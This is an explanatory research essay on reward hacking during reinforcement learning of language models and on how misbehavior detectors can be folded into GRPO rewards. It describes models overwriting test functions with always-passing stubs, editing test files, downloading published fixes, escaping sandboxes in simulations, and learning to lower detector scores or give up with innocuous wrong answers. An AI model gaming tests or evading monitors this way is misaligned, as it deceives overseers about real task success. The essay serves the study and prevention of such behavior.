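# Combining a task reward with a misbehavior detector's signal in reinforcement learning

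## How a task reward and a detector meet in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a grader gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers of language models rely on this method most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can do the grading. The model being trained is called the *policy* because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The score for completing the task is the *task reward*.

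Graders measure success imperfectly, so a policy can sometimes collect the task reward without doing what the designer intended. An attempt that does this is called a *hack*. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for programs that pass a set of tests. The model can write a correct program, or it can include in its answer a new version of the function that runs the tests, one that approves any program. In the second case, the grader gives full reward to a program that doesn't work. Because the algorithm reinforces whatever behavior was rewarded, a hack that first appeared by chance can become common.

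Developers of working systems run into this too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes coding agents that downloaded the published fix for a bug instead of repairing it themselves. *LEGO-RL* (2026), on a training system for coding agents, reports that agents edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before the system's developers added defenses. A model that learns to cheat on tests may also misbehave in other ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems.

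Repairing the grader is usually the better remedy when developers know about the loophole, but often they don't. When Anthropic reviewed its own training environments in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of them, including hackable rewards and broken tasks, and it says that some flawed environments still go undetected. Developers can add a second line of defense with a *detector*, which is any program, language-model judge or activation probe that scores an attempt for misbehavior. They then have to combine its output with the task reward somewhere in training, and where and how they do this determines what the policy learns.

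### A model that can overwrite its own tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built an open-source coding environment. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They had removed every problem the model already solved on all of sixteen tries, and it solved the remaining problems about 20% of the time. An answer earns a reward of 3.0 if it passes all the tests, plus 0.5 if the code compiles.

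The loophole comes from the prompt, which briefly mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the answer defines a function with that name, Python uses it instead of the grader's. The prompt doesn't suggest doing this, but during training the model wrote test functions containing only a bare return statement, functions that print the test values without checking them, and a helper called assertEqual that never raises an error.

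Wong and colleagues could also run every answer against the real tests, so they knew which answers were hacks. They counted an answer as a hack only if it passed the model's own test function and failed the real one. An answer that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem was not a hack, and neither was one that overwrote the tests but failed its own version. This matters for any detector, because an answer can visibly overwrite the tests without being labeled a hack.

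Each setup has ten runs of 400 training steps, with different random seeds that mainly change the order of the problems. A run counts as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, or once the rate of correct answers falls below half its starting value. With no detector, all ten runs counted as hacking.

This happens because a successful hack always earns a reward of 3.5, while an honest attempt that compiles earns 0.5 + 3*q* on average, where *q* is the *solve rate*, the probability that an honest attempt earns the task reward. At the starting solve rate of 0.2, that average is 1.1.

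This pattern doesn't seem specific to Qwen3-4B. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used the same two rewards and the same kind of loophole on two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and saw the same sequence in five seeds of each. At first most overwrites failed, because the model wrote genuine checks that its own wrong program couldn't pass. The models went back to honest solving for about fifteen steps, earned little reward, and then returned to overwriting, this time with test functions that only print. On easier problems, where honest solving earned more reward, Phi-4-mini never returned to overwriting. Both teams planted the loophole and used models of four billion parameters or fewer, so their environments are better for studying the mechanism than for estimating how often it occurs in commercial training.

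### One step of group-based training

Both teams train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Shao, Wang and colleagues. Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO has no such network and instead compares answers to the same prompt with one another. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), by Rad, Filom and colleagues, breaks a GRPO step into four operations.

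1. Sample. The policy writes several answers to each prompt. Wong and colleagues use 16 answers to each of 16 problems, 256 in all.
2. Score. The grader gives answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. Normalize. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's spread (its standard deviation). The result is the *advantage*: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / spread.
4. Update. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

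Here is what that does to a group of 16 answers under the 3.0 + 0.5 reward, assuming that all the code compiles.

| Group of 16 | Mean | Spread | Honest solution | Hack | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 solve, 1 hacks, 12 fail | 1.25 | 1.30 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 solve, 1 hacks, 15 fail | 0.69 | 0.73 | none | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 solve, 1 hacks and loses its 3.0, 12 fail | 1.06 | 1.17 | +2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

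Without a detector, the hack and the honest solutions get exactly the same advantage. On a problem that no honest answer in the group solves, the lone hack gets more than twice as much. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, the spread of the rewards is small, and dividing by it makes the advantages large. Standard GRPO therefore rewards a hack most on the problems where honest attempts fail. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, the hack's advantage would rise only from 2.25 to 2.81 between the same two groups.

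*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, points out that a group of answers whose rewards are all equal gives no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the model. This happens when every answer fails, and also when every answer hacks successfully. Once a policy hacks successfully in every answer, the task reward does not push it back toward honest work, and only a detector or a repaired grader can make the rewards differ again.

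Two more details of GRPO matter for detectors. In the usual setup, where the reward arrives at the end of an answer, every token (roughly a word fragment) in the answer receives the same advantage. If an answer loses reward for overwriting the tests, the update therefore also discourages the correct code in that answer, and only comparison across many answers can separate the two. GRPO also has a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one it started from. Shao and colleagues put this penalty directly in the loss (the quantity that the update minimizes) rather than in the reward, so it does not affect the advantages.

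### What a detector reports

Detectors come in three kinds. A *rule* is a fixed program, such as one that searches the answer for a second definition of run_tests(). A *language-model judge* is another model that reads the attempt and grades it. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as the policy processes the attempt.

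Wong and colleagues tried the latter two. Their main judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B, received a description of the grading that didn't mention the loophole and returned a whole number from 0 to 10. They trained their main probe on examples of deception unrelated to LeetCode. This is fairly realistic, since a developer who already had examples of the exact hack could probably close the loophole.

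Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the detector's output is the *score*, *s*. Comparing it with a *threshold* turns it into a yes-or-no *flag*. Two rates describe how good the flags are:

- the *detection rate*, *t*, is the share of hacks that the detector flags (also called recall);
- the *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of honest attempts that it flags (also called the false-positive rate).

Youden's index, *J* = *t* − *f*, is the share of hacks the detector flags minus the share of honest attempts it flags. Rad and colleagues use it for graders that sometimes accept wrong answers, and it applies unchanged to hack detectors. A perfect detector has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0 the flags contain no information about hacking, and below 0 the detector flags honest attempts more often than hacks.

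Wong and colleagues measured these rates on held-out coding answers before using the detectors in training:

| Detector | Threshold | *t* | *f* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Probe, standard | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.096 | 0.41 |
| Probe, loose | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.48 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.035 | 0.64 |

The three probe rows describe the same probe at different thresholds. Changing only the threshold takes it from missing seven hacks in eight to flagging four honest answers in ten. *J* is highest at the loose setting, but that setting isn't necessarily best, because *J* counts a missed hack and a false alarm as equally bad and a training rule generally won't. The standard threshold was set to give 5% false alarms on the probe's own validation data, but its calibration slipped on coding answers, where it gave nearly 10%.

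*J* also doesn't account for how common hacks are, and they are rare early in training. If one attempt in a hundred is a hack, about one in twenty of the standard probe's flags is correct, and the rest are on honest work.

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, to give accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. If the flips hit hacks and honest answers equally often, these detectors have *J* of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their mistakes follow no pattern, so the policy can't learn to exploit them. A real probe or judge makes patterned mistakes, so the rates in the table hold only until the policy starts to change in response.

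### Where the detector's output can enter

The earliest point at which a detector can act is before an action runs. This applies mainly to agents, which take many actions on the way to an answer. For its evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The company then added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Simple rules can also act at this point. For example, *LEGO-RL* lists a firewall that stops agents from downloading the reference fix.

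The detector can change an attempt's reward once the attempt is complete, which is the most common arrangement in recent coding systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that examines only the submissions that passed the tests, and those it classes as successful hacks get zero. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) also gives confirmed hacks zero and counts them as failures when it computes the group's mean. Despite its name, Wu and Tang's "Advantage Modification" changes the reward before normalization, so the group's mean and spread reflect the penalty. In the earlier table of advantages, removing the hack's 3.0 reward turns its advantage negative and raises those of the three honest solutions from +1.73 to +2.08. A false alarm likewise lowers an honest solution's advantage and raises those of the other answers in its group.

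The detector can instead decide which samples count, which Wong and colleagues call screening. A flagged answer is left out of the group's mean and spread, and it affects the update only through the KL penalty. In the group with three solutions and one hack, screening the hack leaves fifteen answers, with an advantage of +2.00 for each solution and −0.50 for each failure. The hack has no advantage term, whereas under the reward penalty its advantage was −0.48. In their coding environment, the detectors act only through the reward or through screening. The standard reward penalty is 3.0, which leaves a flagged hack with only the 0.5 for compiling.

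The last place the detector's signal can enter training is the loss. With a reward, the algorithm receives only a score for each attempt, so the policy has to find out by trial what lowers the detector's score. If the detector is a probe, developers can add its score to the loss and compute which small change to each of the policy's parameters would lower that score. This requires a detector that is differentiable from end to end, which rules out a text search and a judge that returns only a whole number. The resulting gradient is the most exact information about the detector that training can receive, and the policy can use it either to stop hacking or only to hide the hacking from the probe.

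## What each combination rule pays for honest work and for cheating

Group-based training reinforces whatever scores above its group's average, so some arithmetic about average reward gives a first forecast of what a combination rule will teach. Rad and colleagues make this precise by treating GRPO as a contest among kinds of answers. In their model, the share *p* of each kind changes roughly as in the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology:

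change in *p* ∝ *p* × (average advantage of this kind − average advantage of all answers)

Kinds of answers that earn above-average reward become more common, and those that earn less die out. A kind of answer that the policy never samples can't spread, whether it is a hack or a correct solution.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reaches the same comparison from a single group. It studies models that can either bluff for a sure reward or try for an uncertain one, and its formula also applies to hacking. Suppose *k* of the *n* answers in a group are hacks, which earn *H* on average, and the rest are honest attempts, which earn *W* on average. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, a hack's expected advantage is (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*H* − *W*), and an honest attempt's is *k*/*n* × (*W* − *H*). The group's composition changes the size of these advantages, but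 their signs depend only on whether *H* or *W* is larger.

To compute *H* and *W*, we give passing a reward of 1 and failing a reward of 0. We assume that a hack always passes and that honest attempts draw false alarms equally often whether or not they succeed. The running example uses a solve rate *q* of 0.35, a detection rate *t* of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.1. The detection and false-alarm rates match the simulated 90%-accurate detector of Wong and colleagues, and the solve rate matches the average they report for the point where hacking breaks out. Without a detector, the hack gets a reward of 1 and honest work gets 0.35 on average.

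### Subtracting a fixed penalty

The simplest rule subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every flagged attempt. A hack then earns 1 − λ*t* on average and honest work earns *q* − λ*f*. Honest work earns more when

λ > (1 − *q*) / (*t* − *f*)

The break-even penalty weight is the reward that a policy gives up by being honest, divided by Youden's index, *J*. At *J* = 0, no penalty is large enough, because it lowers the reward for hacks and honest work equally. In the running example, the break-even weight is 0.65/0.8, or about 0.81. At λ = 1, a hack earns 0.10 and honest work earns 0.25.

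Wong and colleagues put the reward in their coding environment at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Multiplying 0.10 and 0.25 by the 3.0 for passing and adding the 0.5 for compiling gives these figures. The reward for an honest attempt is 1.25 only if the penalty also applies to honest attempts that fail. If it applied only to correct ones, the reward would be about 1.45.

Because *q* varies by problem, so does the break-even weight. A problem that the policy solves 80% of the time needs a λ above 0.25, while one that it never solves needs a λ above 1.25. With λ fixed at 1, hacking earns more reward than honest work on every problem with a solve rate below 0.2. The average solve rate in Wong and colleagues' environment is 0.2 at the start of training. A developer therefore has to set λ high enough for the hardest problems or accept that training will reinforce hacks on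 them.

A weight of 1 also matters because, at or below it, a hack that the detector catches with full certainty still earns 1 − λ, at least as much as an honest failure. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with penalties proportional to a detector's score. Cheating persisted at weights of 0.5 and 1, and they point to this ranking as an explanation.

### Canceling the reward with a gate or a veto

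A *gate* multiplies the task reward instead of subtracting from it. In the binary version the factor is 0 for a flagged attempt and 1 otherwise, so a hack earns 1 − *t* and honest work earns *q*(1 − *f*). Honest work earns more when

*q* > (1 − *t*) / (1 − *f*)

For the example detector the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. At *q* = 0.35 the hack earns 0.10 and honest work earns 0.315.

Under the gate, the hack earns the same as under a penalty of 1, but honest work earns 0.065 more. The difference comes from honest attempts that fail and also draw a false alarm, which receive −1 under the penalty and 0 under the gate. This difference equals *f*(1 − *q*), so it is largest when problems are hard and the detector often raises false alarms.

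A binary gate has no weight to increase. If a problem's solve rate is below the threshold, the developer has to get a better detector, move the detector's threshold, or change the rule.

One such change is a *veto* with a negative floor, which replaces the reward of any flagged attempt with −*v*. A hack earns (1 − *t*) − *vt* and honest work earns *q*(1 − *f*) − *vf*. Honest work earns more when

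*v* > [(1 − *t*) − *q*(1 − *f*)] / (*t* − *f*)

If the right-hand side is negative, a floor of zero is enough, and a veto with *v* = 0 is the same as the binary gate. The example gate fails on a problem with a solve rate of 0.05, because the expected reward is 0.10 for hacking and 0.045 for honest work. Lowering the floor to −0.07 is enough to give honest work the higher expected reward.

The veto seems better than a penalty. A veto with a floor of −*v* and a penalty of 1 + *v* both lower a hack's reward from 1 to −*v*, but an honest failure with a false alarm loses only *v* under the veto, compared with 1 + *v* under the penalty.

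### Giving up as a third option

A heavier penalty is always safer if the policy can choose only between honest work and the hack, as assumed so far. In practice, it can also write a wrong answer that looks innocent. If the detector never flags that answer, it gets a reward of 0 under every one of these rules, so honest work has to get a higher reward than both 0 and the hack.

Under a penalty, honest work earns more than giving up only if *q* − λ*f* > 0, which means λ < *q*/*f*. Together with the earlier condition this bounds the weight on both sides:

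(1 − *q*) / (*t* − *f*) < λ < *q* / *f*

In the running example, λ must lie between 0.81 and 3.5. At λ = 4, the hack earns −2.6, honest work earns −0.05, and the harmless wrong answer earns 0, so training favors the wrong answer. The lower bound on λ is below the upper one only when *q* > *f*/*t*, which is 0.11 for the example detector. If a problem's solve rate is lower than that, any penalty large enough to push the hack's reward below 0 also pushes the reward for honest work below 0.

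A gate doesn't have this problem, because honest work earns *q*(1 − *f*), which can't fall below 0. A veto has a milder version of it. The floor must satisfy *v* < *q*(1 − *f*)/*f*, and a workable floor exists when *q* > *f*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *f*)]. For the example detector, the solve rate *q* must exceed about 0.012, roughly a ninth of what the penalty requires.

Wong and colleagues saw policies do this. In 12 of their 670 training runs, correctness collapsed without hacking taking over, and most of these runs had a detector in the reward. One policy answered a problem about counting integers with a function that returned its own input. The detector scored this answer 0.03, and the answer earned a reward of 0.45, nearly the full 0.5 for compiling. Other policies printed "Hello, world!" or filled the answer with blank space. In the run they describe in most detail, almost all the flags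 before the collapse were false alarms. Wrong answers without a flag therefore earned more than wrong answers with one, so training reinforced the unflagged answers.

Research on teaching models to say "I don't know" has the same structure, except that giving up is sometimes the right choice. *TIAR* (2026) shows that a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. More generally, if a wrong answer carries a penalty of λ and the chance of being right is *p*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when λ < *p*/(1 − *p*). Bottman and Oblomkov tested this limit on grade-school math with a model that was right 70% of the time, for which the limit is about 2.3. A run with a penalty of about 3 kept answering, and two runs with a penalty of about 9 almost stopped.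 In *Abstain-R1* (2026), models that were not penalized for declining answerable questions declined far more of them, and their accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. Adding a penalty for wrongly declining restored their accuracy.

That remedy is hard to apply to programming tasks. An abstention is explicit, so it can be rewarded differently from a wrong answer, but test results don't show whether a policy gave up or tried and failed.

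### The same arithmetic with real detectors

The example detector misses one hack in ten and flags one honest attempt in ten. When these two error rates are equal (*t* = 1 − *f*), the penalty and the gate require the same minimum solve rate. Real detectors have unequal error rates, and the choice of rule then makes a large difference. The requirements below are for the detectors that Wong and colleagues measured before training, again at *q* = 0.35.

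| Detector | *t* | *f* | Workable penalty λ | Gate needs *q* above | Workable floor *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict | 0.13 | 0.008 | 5.3 to 44 | 0.88 | 4.3 to 43 |
| Probe, standard | 0.51 | 0.096 | 1.57 to 3.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 to 3.3 |
| Probe, loose | 0.88 | 0.397 | none | 0.20 | 0 to 0.53 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 0.67 | 0.035 | 1.02 to 10 | 0.34 | 0 to 9.6 |

A penalty can make up for missed hacks by charging more for the ones the detector catches, but false alarms narrow its range and eventually close it. A gate puts up with false alarms and has no remedy for missed hacks. The strict and standard probes would therefore work with a penalty and fail as gates, and for the loose probe it is the other way around. (Penalties as large as 5 or 40 times the task reward are workable only on paper. They would make the detector by far the largest influence on training.)

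Wong and colleagues' standard penalty corresponds to λ = 1. This is below the minimum for the standard probe, so the hack earns 0.49 and honest work earns 0.25. With the judge, the hack earns 0.33 and honest work earns 0.32. By this calculation, honest work has no advantage under either detector, and most of these runs did go on to hack. The probe looks worse at the initial solve rate of 0.2, where λ would have to lie between 1.93 and 2.08.

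Running the detector only on attempts that pass widens the range of workable penalties without a better detector. The judge in the *Beam Model Technical Report* works this way. An honest attempt then risks a false alarm only when it succeeds, so honest work has an expected reward of *q*(1 − λ*f*). That beats giving up whenever λ < 1/*f*, at any solve rate above zero. The loose probe, which had no workable penalty before, would have a workable range between 0.88 and 2.5. However, failed attempts to cheat go unpunished, and Jiang and colleagues argue that training should discourage those too.

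### When the penalty follows the score

A developer can also use the detector's score *s* without a threshold. The penalty becomes λ*s*, and the formulas above still hold if *t* is the average score of hacks and *f* is the average score of honest attempts. The gate then multiplies the task reward by 1 − *s*.

With a continuous score, the policy can also gain by making an answer look slightly less suspicious. Under the penalty, lowering the score by 0.1 gains 0.1λ, whether the answer is right or wrong. Under the gate, it gains 0.1 times the task reward, which is 0.1 for an answer that passed and nothing for one that failed. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derives this difference for answer length, which developers also want to hold down. When a length penalty was added to the reward, policies quickly learned to write short answers and did worse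 at the task, at every penalty weight tested. When the reward was instead multiplied by a length factor, task reward kept improving.

The two rules differ most when every answer in a group fails. All the task rewards are 0, so under the gate all the products are 0 and the group has no effect. Under the penalty, only the detector's scores differ between answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the penalties, which cancels λ, so a tiny penalty weight produces the same advantages as a large one. Each answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its detector score falls below the group average. On hard problems, where such groups are common, a graded penalty in effect trains the policy to lower its detector scores.

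*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a similar problem with a search agent whose reward added points for good search behavior to points for correct answers. By step 1,000 of one run, the reward had risen to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the behavior terms by a function of correctness, so that wrong answers no longer earned points for good behavior. Verma also warns that with this rule the model learns nothing on tasks where almost no attempt succeeds.

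A gate also doesn't protect the detector from successful hacks, which are the attempts that matter most. It removes the incentive to lower the detector's score only when the answer fails the task. A successful hack has a task reward of 1, so it gains as much from a lower detector score as it would under a penalty with λ = 1.

### Leaving flagged attempts out

Under screening, the only hacks that count are those the detector missed, and they keep their full reward of 1. The remaining honest attempts still receive an average reward of *q*, the solve rate. Unless the detector is perfect, hacking therefore receives more reward than honest work whenever *q* is below 1.

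Screening changes only how fast the policy learns to hack. The policy learns from a fraction 1 − *t* of its hacks, so a detector that catches 90% of them cuts the early push toward hacking to about a tenth. If the detector catches all of them, the average push is zero, but screening still doesn't push the policy away from hacking. This fits a result from Wong and colleagues, in which four of ten runs screened with perfect labels still ended in hacking.

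In the earlier example of a group of 16 with three honest solutions and one hack, the hack's advantage is +1.73 if the detector misses it. If the detector flags it, the advantage is −0.48 under the standard penalty and zero under screening. With a detection rate of 0.9 and no false alarms, the hack's average advantage is −0.26 under the penalty and +0.17 under screening.

If no honest answer in the group is correct, as happens on problems the policy can't yet solve, a penalty equal to the task reward (λ = 1) discourages hacking no more than screening does. A hack that the detector misses gets an advantage of +3.87 under either rule. After the penalty, a flagged hack has the same reward as the honest failures, so every advantage in the group is zero. The hack's average advantage is therefore +0.39 under both rules.

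### The rules side by side

| Rule | Hack earns | Honest work earns | Honest work beats hacking when | Honest work beats giving up when | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 | *q* | never, if *q* < 1 | *q* > 0 | any reliable hack |
| Fixed penalty λ | 1 − λ*t* | *q* − λ*f* | λ > (1 − *q*)/(*t* − *f*) | λ < *q*/*f* | no λ works if *q* ≤ *f*/*t* |
| Graded penalty λ*s* | as above, with average scores for *t* and *f* | as above | as above | as above | groups that all fail train only on the score |
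| Binary gate | 1 − *t* | *q*(1 − *f*) | *q* > (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*) | *q* > 0 | hard problems, or many missed hacks |
| Veto to −*v* | (1 − *t*) − *vt* | *q*(1 − *f*) − *vf* | *v* > [(1 − *t*) − *q*(1 − *f*)]/(*t* − *f*) | *v* < *q*(1 − *f*)/*f* | no *v* works if *q* ≤ *f*(1 − *t*)/[*t*(1 − *f*)] |
| Screening | 1, on attempts that count | *q*, on attempts that count | never, if *q* < 1 and *t* < 1 | *q* > 0 | slows hacks but never discourages them |

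The table assumes that *t* > *f*. The column on giving up assumes that the detector never flags the failed answer.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Bottman and Oblomkov ran the most direct test of this kind of forecast. In their main experiments, a bluff always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* if a program can verify it, which happens at a rate *p* measured before training, so the two have equal expected reward when *pr* = *b*. They trained on both sides of that point in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, bug finding with two code models, and math with the option to abstain. No run with *pr* above *b* ended in wholesale bluffing. The forecast was less accurate when *pr* was below *b*, where some runs stayed honest despite the prediction that they would bluff.

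Those runs stayed honest because the solve rate isn't constant. Honest attempts improve with training, and if they improve fast enough, they become the better choice before the policy stops making them. Matching runs tested this explanation by rewarding honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that improving earned nothing. In nine pairs below break-even, all nine random-reward runs collapsed into bluffing, while five of the normal runs stayed honest and two ended in between. Improvement prevents the collapse only just below break-even, in a range reported for one model as 92% to 95% of the break-even ratio. A developer who computes λ from the initial solve rate will therefore err slightly on the side of caution.

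Dividing by the spread also moves the break-even points. For example, consider a group of 16 attempts at a problem in which one is a hack and the other 15 are honest failures, with a detection rate of 0.9, no false alarms and λ = 1.05. The honest failures get a reward of 0. The hack gets 1 if the detector misses it and −0.05 if the detector flags it, so its average reward is higher, at 0.055. But the division gives a lone outlier the same size of advantage however far its reward is from the rest. The hack's advantage is therefore +3.87 if missed and −3.87 if flagged, or about −3.1 on average. In such groups, the average advantage depends on how often the hack's reward is above 0, and hardly on how far above. Bottman and Oblomkov trained without the division, and they calculate that on one model the division would have lowered the break-even reward for honest work from about 1.3*b* to *b*.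 Wong and colleagues trained with it, so the thresholds given above for their detectors are approximate.

The formulas also treat each problem separately, but an update on one prompt changes the policy's answers to others. In the bug-finding task, calling a program correct is a bluff if it has a bug and the right answer if it doesn't. When the reward for finding bugs was three times the break-even level, both code models began to report bugs that weren't there. After 100 steps they recognized 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. A heavy penalty for overwriting tests might similarly discourage a policy from writing tests when a user asks for them, though neither team measured this.

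Two of the assumptions about hacks are also doubtful. First, hacks don't always pass. Wu and Tang found that most early overwrites failed, so hacking initially brings less reward than the formulas imply. Second, *t* and *f* change during training. By the formulas, a hack's lead over honest work is 0.25 with a simulated detector that has 70% accuracy, 0.24 with the standard probe, and only 0.01 with the judge. Yet Wong and colleagues found that the simulated detector suppressed hacking as well as or better than the other two. Its errors were random, so the policy couldn't adapt to them.

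## Subtracting a penalty, grading it, or dropping flagged samples

If we consider only average reward, fixed and graded penalties have the same break-even weight, and dropping flagged samples never makes honest work the better choice. The three rules differ in other ways during training, because GRPO compares the answers in a group before it updates the policy. Wong and colleagues measured these differences by running their detectors under all three rules.

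### Implementing the rules

To apply a fixed penalty, the developer scores a set of honest answers with the detector and picks a threshold that flags a tolerable share of them. During training, the developer subtracts λ from the reward of every answer that scores above the threshold.

A graded penalty subtracts λ*s* and needs no threshold, but it works as intended only if the scores use the whole range from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the penalty can be much weaker than its nominal weight. The Qwen3 235B judge had a threshold of 0.30, so a hack that scored just above it would have received only about 30% of the full penalty. Wong and colleagues stretched the judge's scores so that 0.30 became 0.5, and scaled the rest linearly on either side. A raw score of 0.15 becomes 0.25, and 0.65 becomes 0.75.

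The main drawback of screening is that it discards data. At the loose threshold, the probe flags about 40% of honest answers, which shrinks a group of 16 to nine or ten. If the remaining answers all have the same reward, the group contributes nothing to training.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses a rule halfway between screening and a penalty to train reasoning models that keep writing after they have settled on an answer. A flagged answer gets a reward of zero and an advantage of zero, but the zero reward still counts toward the group's mean. In the earlier group of 16 with three solutions and one hack, the honest answers get the same advantages as under the standard penalty. The flagged hack gets 0 instead of −0.48, so training doesn't push against it. On 131 held-out programming problems, the share of answers that the paper's probe classed as padded fell from 27% to 8%. The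 final model solved 24 problems, against 28 for ordinary GRPO, a difference too small to mean much.

### When normalization cancels the weight

In groups where every answer fails, dividing by the spread cancels the penalty's weight λ, whether the penalty is fixed or graded. A developer who chooses a small λ to avoid relying too much on the detector therefore doesn't reduce its influence in those groups.

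Take a group of eight answers that all fail, and suppose the detector flags one. The flagged answer has a reward of −λ and the others have 0. The mean is −λ/8 and the spread is 0.331λ. The flagged answer's advantage is therefore

(−λ + λ/8) / 0.331λ = −2.65

and each of the others gets (λ/8) / 0.331λ = +0.38. A λ of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a λ of 10. (Some training code computes the spread with *n* − 1 in the denominator. That gives −2.47 and +0.35, and λ cancels in the same way.)

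The weight matters again when the task rewards differ. The table compares this group with one where two of the eight answers solve the problem and the detector flags one of the six failures.

| λ | Two solve: solution | Two solve: unflagged failure | Two solve: flagged failure | None solve: unflagged failure | None solve: flagged failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
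| 0.5 | +1.64 | −0.38 | −1.39 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 1 | +1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 2 | +1.15 | 0 | −2.31 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When none of the answers solves the problem, the detector supplies the entire signal. Training then makes seven wrong answers more likely only because the detector didn't flag them. Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. If all attempts are honest, all eight fail 17% of the time at a solve rate of 0.2 and 66% of the time at a solve rate of 0.05. Even when two answers solve the problem, raising λ from 0 to 2 reduces the reinforcement of each solution by a third.

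*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for small extra rewards in general. It also cautions that the size of the update depends on the gradients, the clipping of large changes and the KL penalty as well as the advantage.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation without a misbehavior detector, on agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents received 10 for completing the task and a small extra reward for accurately predicting what they would observe next. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, with no trend, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. In the typical collapse, the agents predicted their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the spread, success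 returned to the level of runs without the extra reward. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly.

For a detector, leaving out the division has the same benefit. In the group of eight failures, the flagged answer gets −0.875λ and the others +0.125λ, so a small weight has a small effect. *GDPO* (2026) instead proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them. A developer could then multiply the detector's part by λ after the division, so that λ no longer cancels. But separate normalization would also make tiny differences in the detector's scores count as much as large ones, even in groups with several correct solutions, which makes it a doubtful choice for a graded penalty.

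When every answer in a group fails, a graded penalty based on a probe's score almost always produces a training signal, since two answers rarely have exactly the same score. With a judge that returns whole numbers from 0 to 10, a graded penalty produces no signal if every answer gets the same score. A fixed penalty produces a signal only if the detector flags some answers and not others, but false alarms make this common. If false alarms are independent, the standard probe flags at least one answer in 80% of groups of 16 honest failures, and the judge does so in 43%. Screening produces no signal in groups where every answer fails, because the remaining answers have equal rewards.

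### Three rules, three weights and several thresholds

In their coding environment, Wong and colleagues varied the detector's influence in three ways. They used penalties of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0, which are 0.5, 1 and 2 times the 3.0 reward for passing. They tested different weights only with probes.

| What they varied | Low influence | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | screening | fixed penalty | graded penalty |
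| Weight λ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Probe's intended false-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 2.1% | 3.5% | highest it allows |

To put these settings on one scale, they defined *monitor reward dominance*, which compares the average penalty with the rest of the reward:

average over the first 20 steps of |penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for passing|)

At the start of training, the average reward without a detector is about 1.1. The standard probe flags 9.6% of honest answers, so a penalty of 3.0 per flag averages 0.29 per honest answer. Dividing this by the average reward gives a dominance of roughly 0.26. Doubling the weight doubles dominance to about 0.52, and moving to the loose threshold raises it to about 1.1. The same estimate for the judge at the standard setting is 0.1, within the reported range of 0 to 0.15 for judges.

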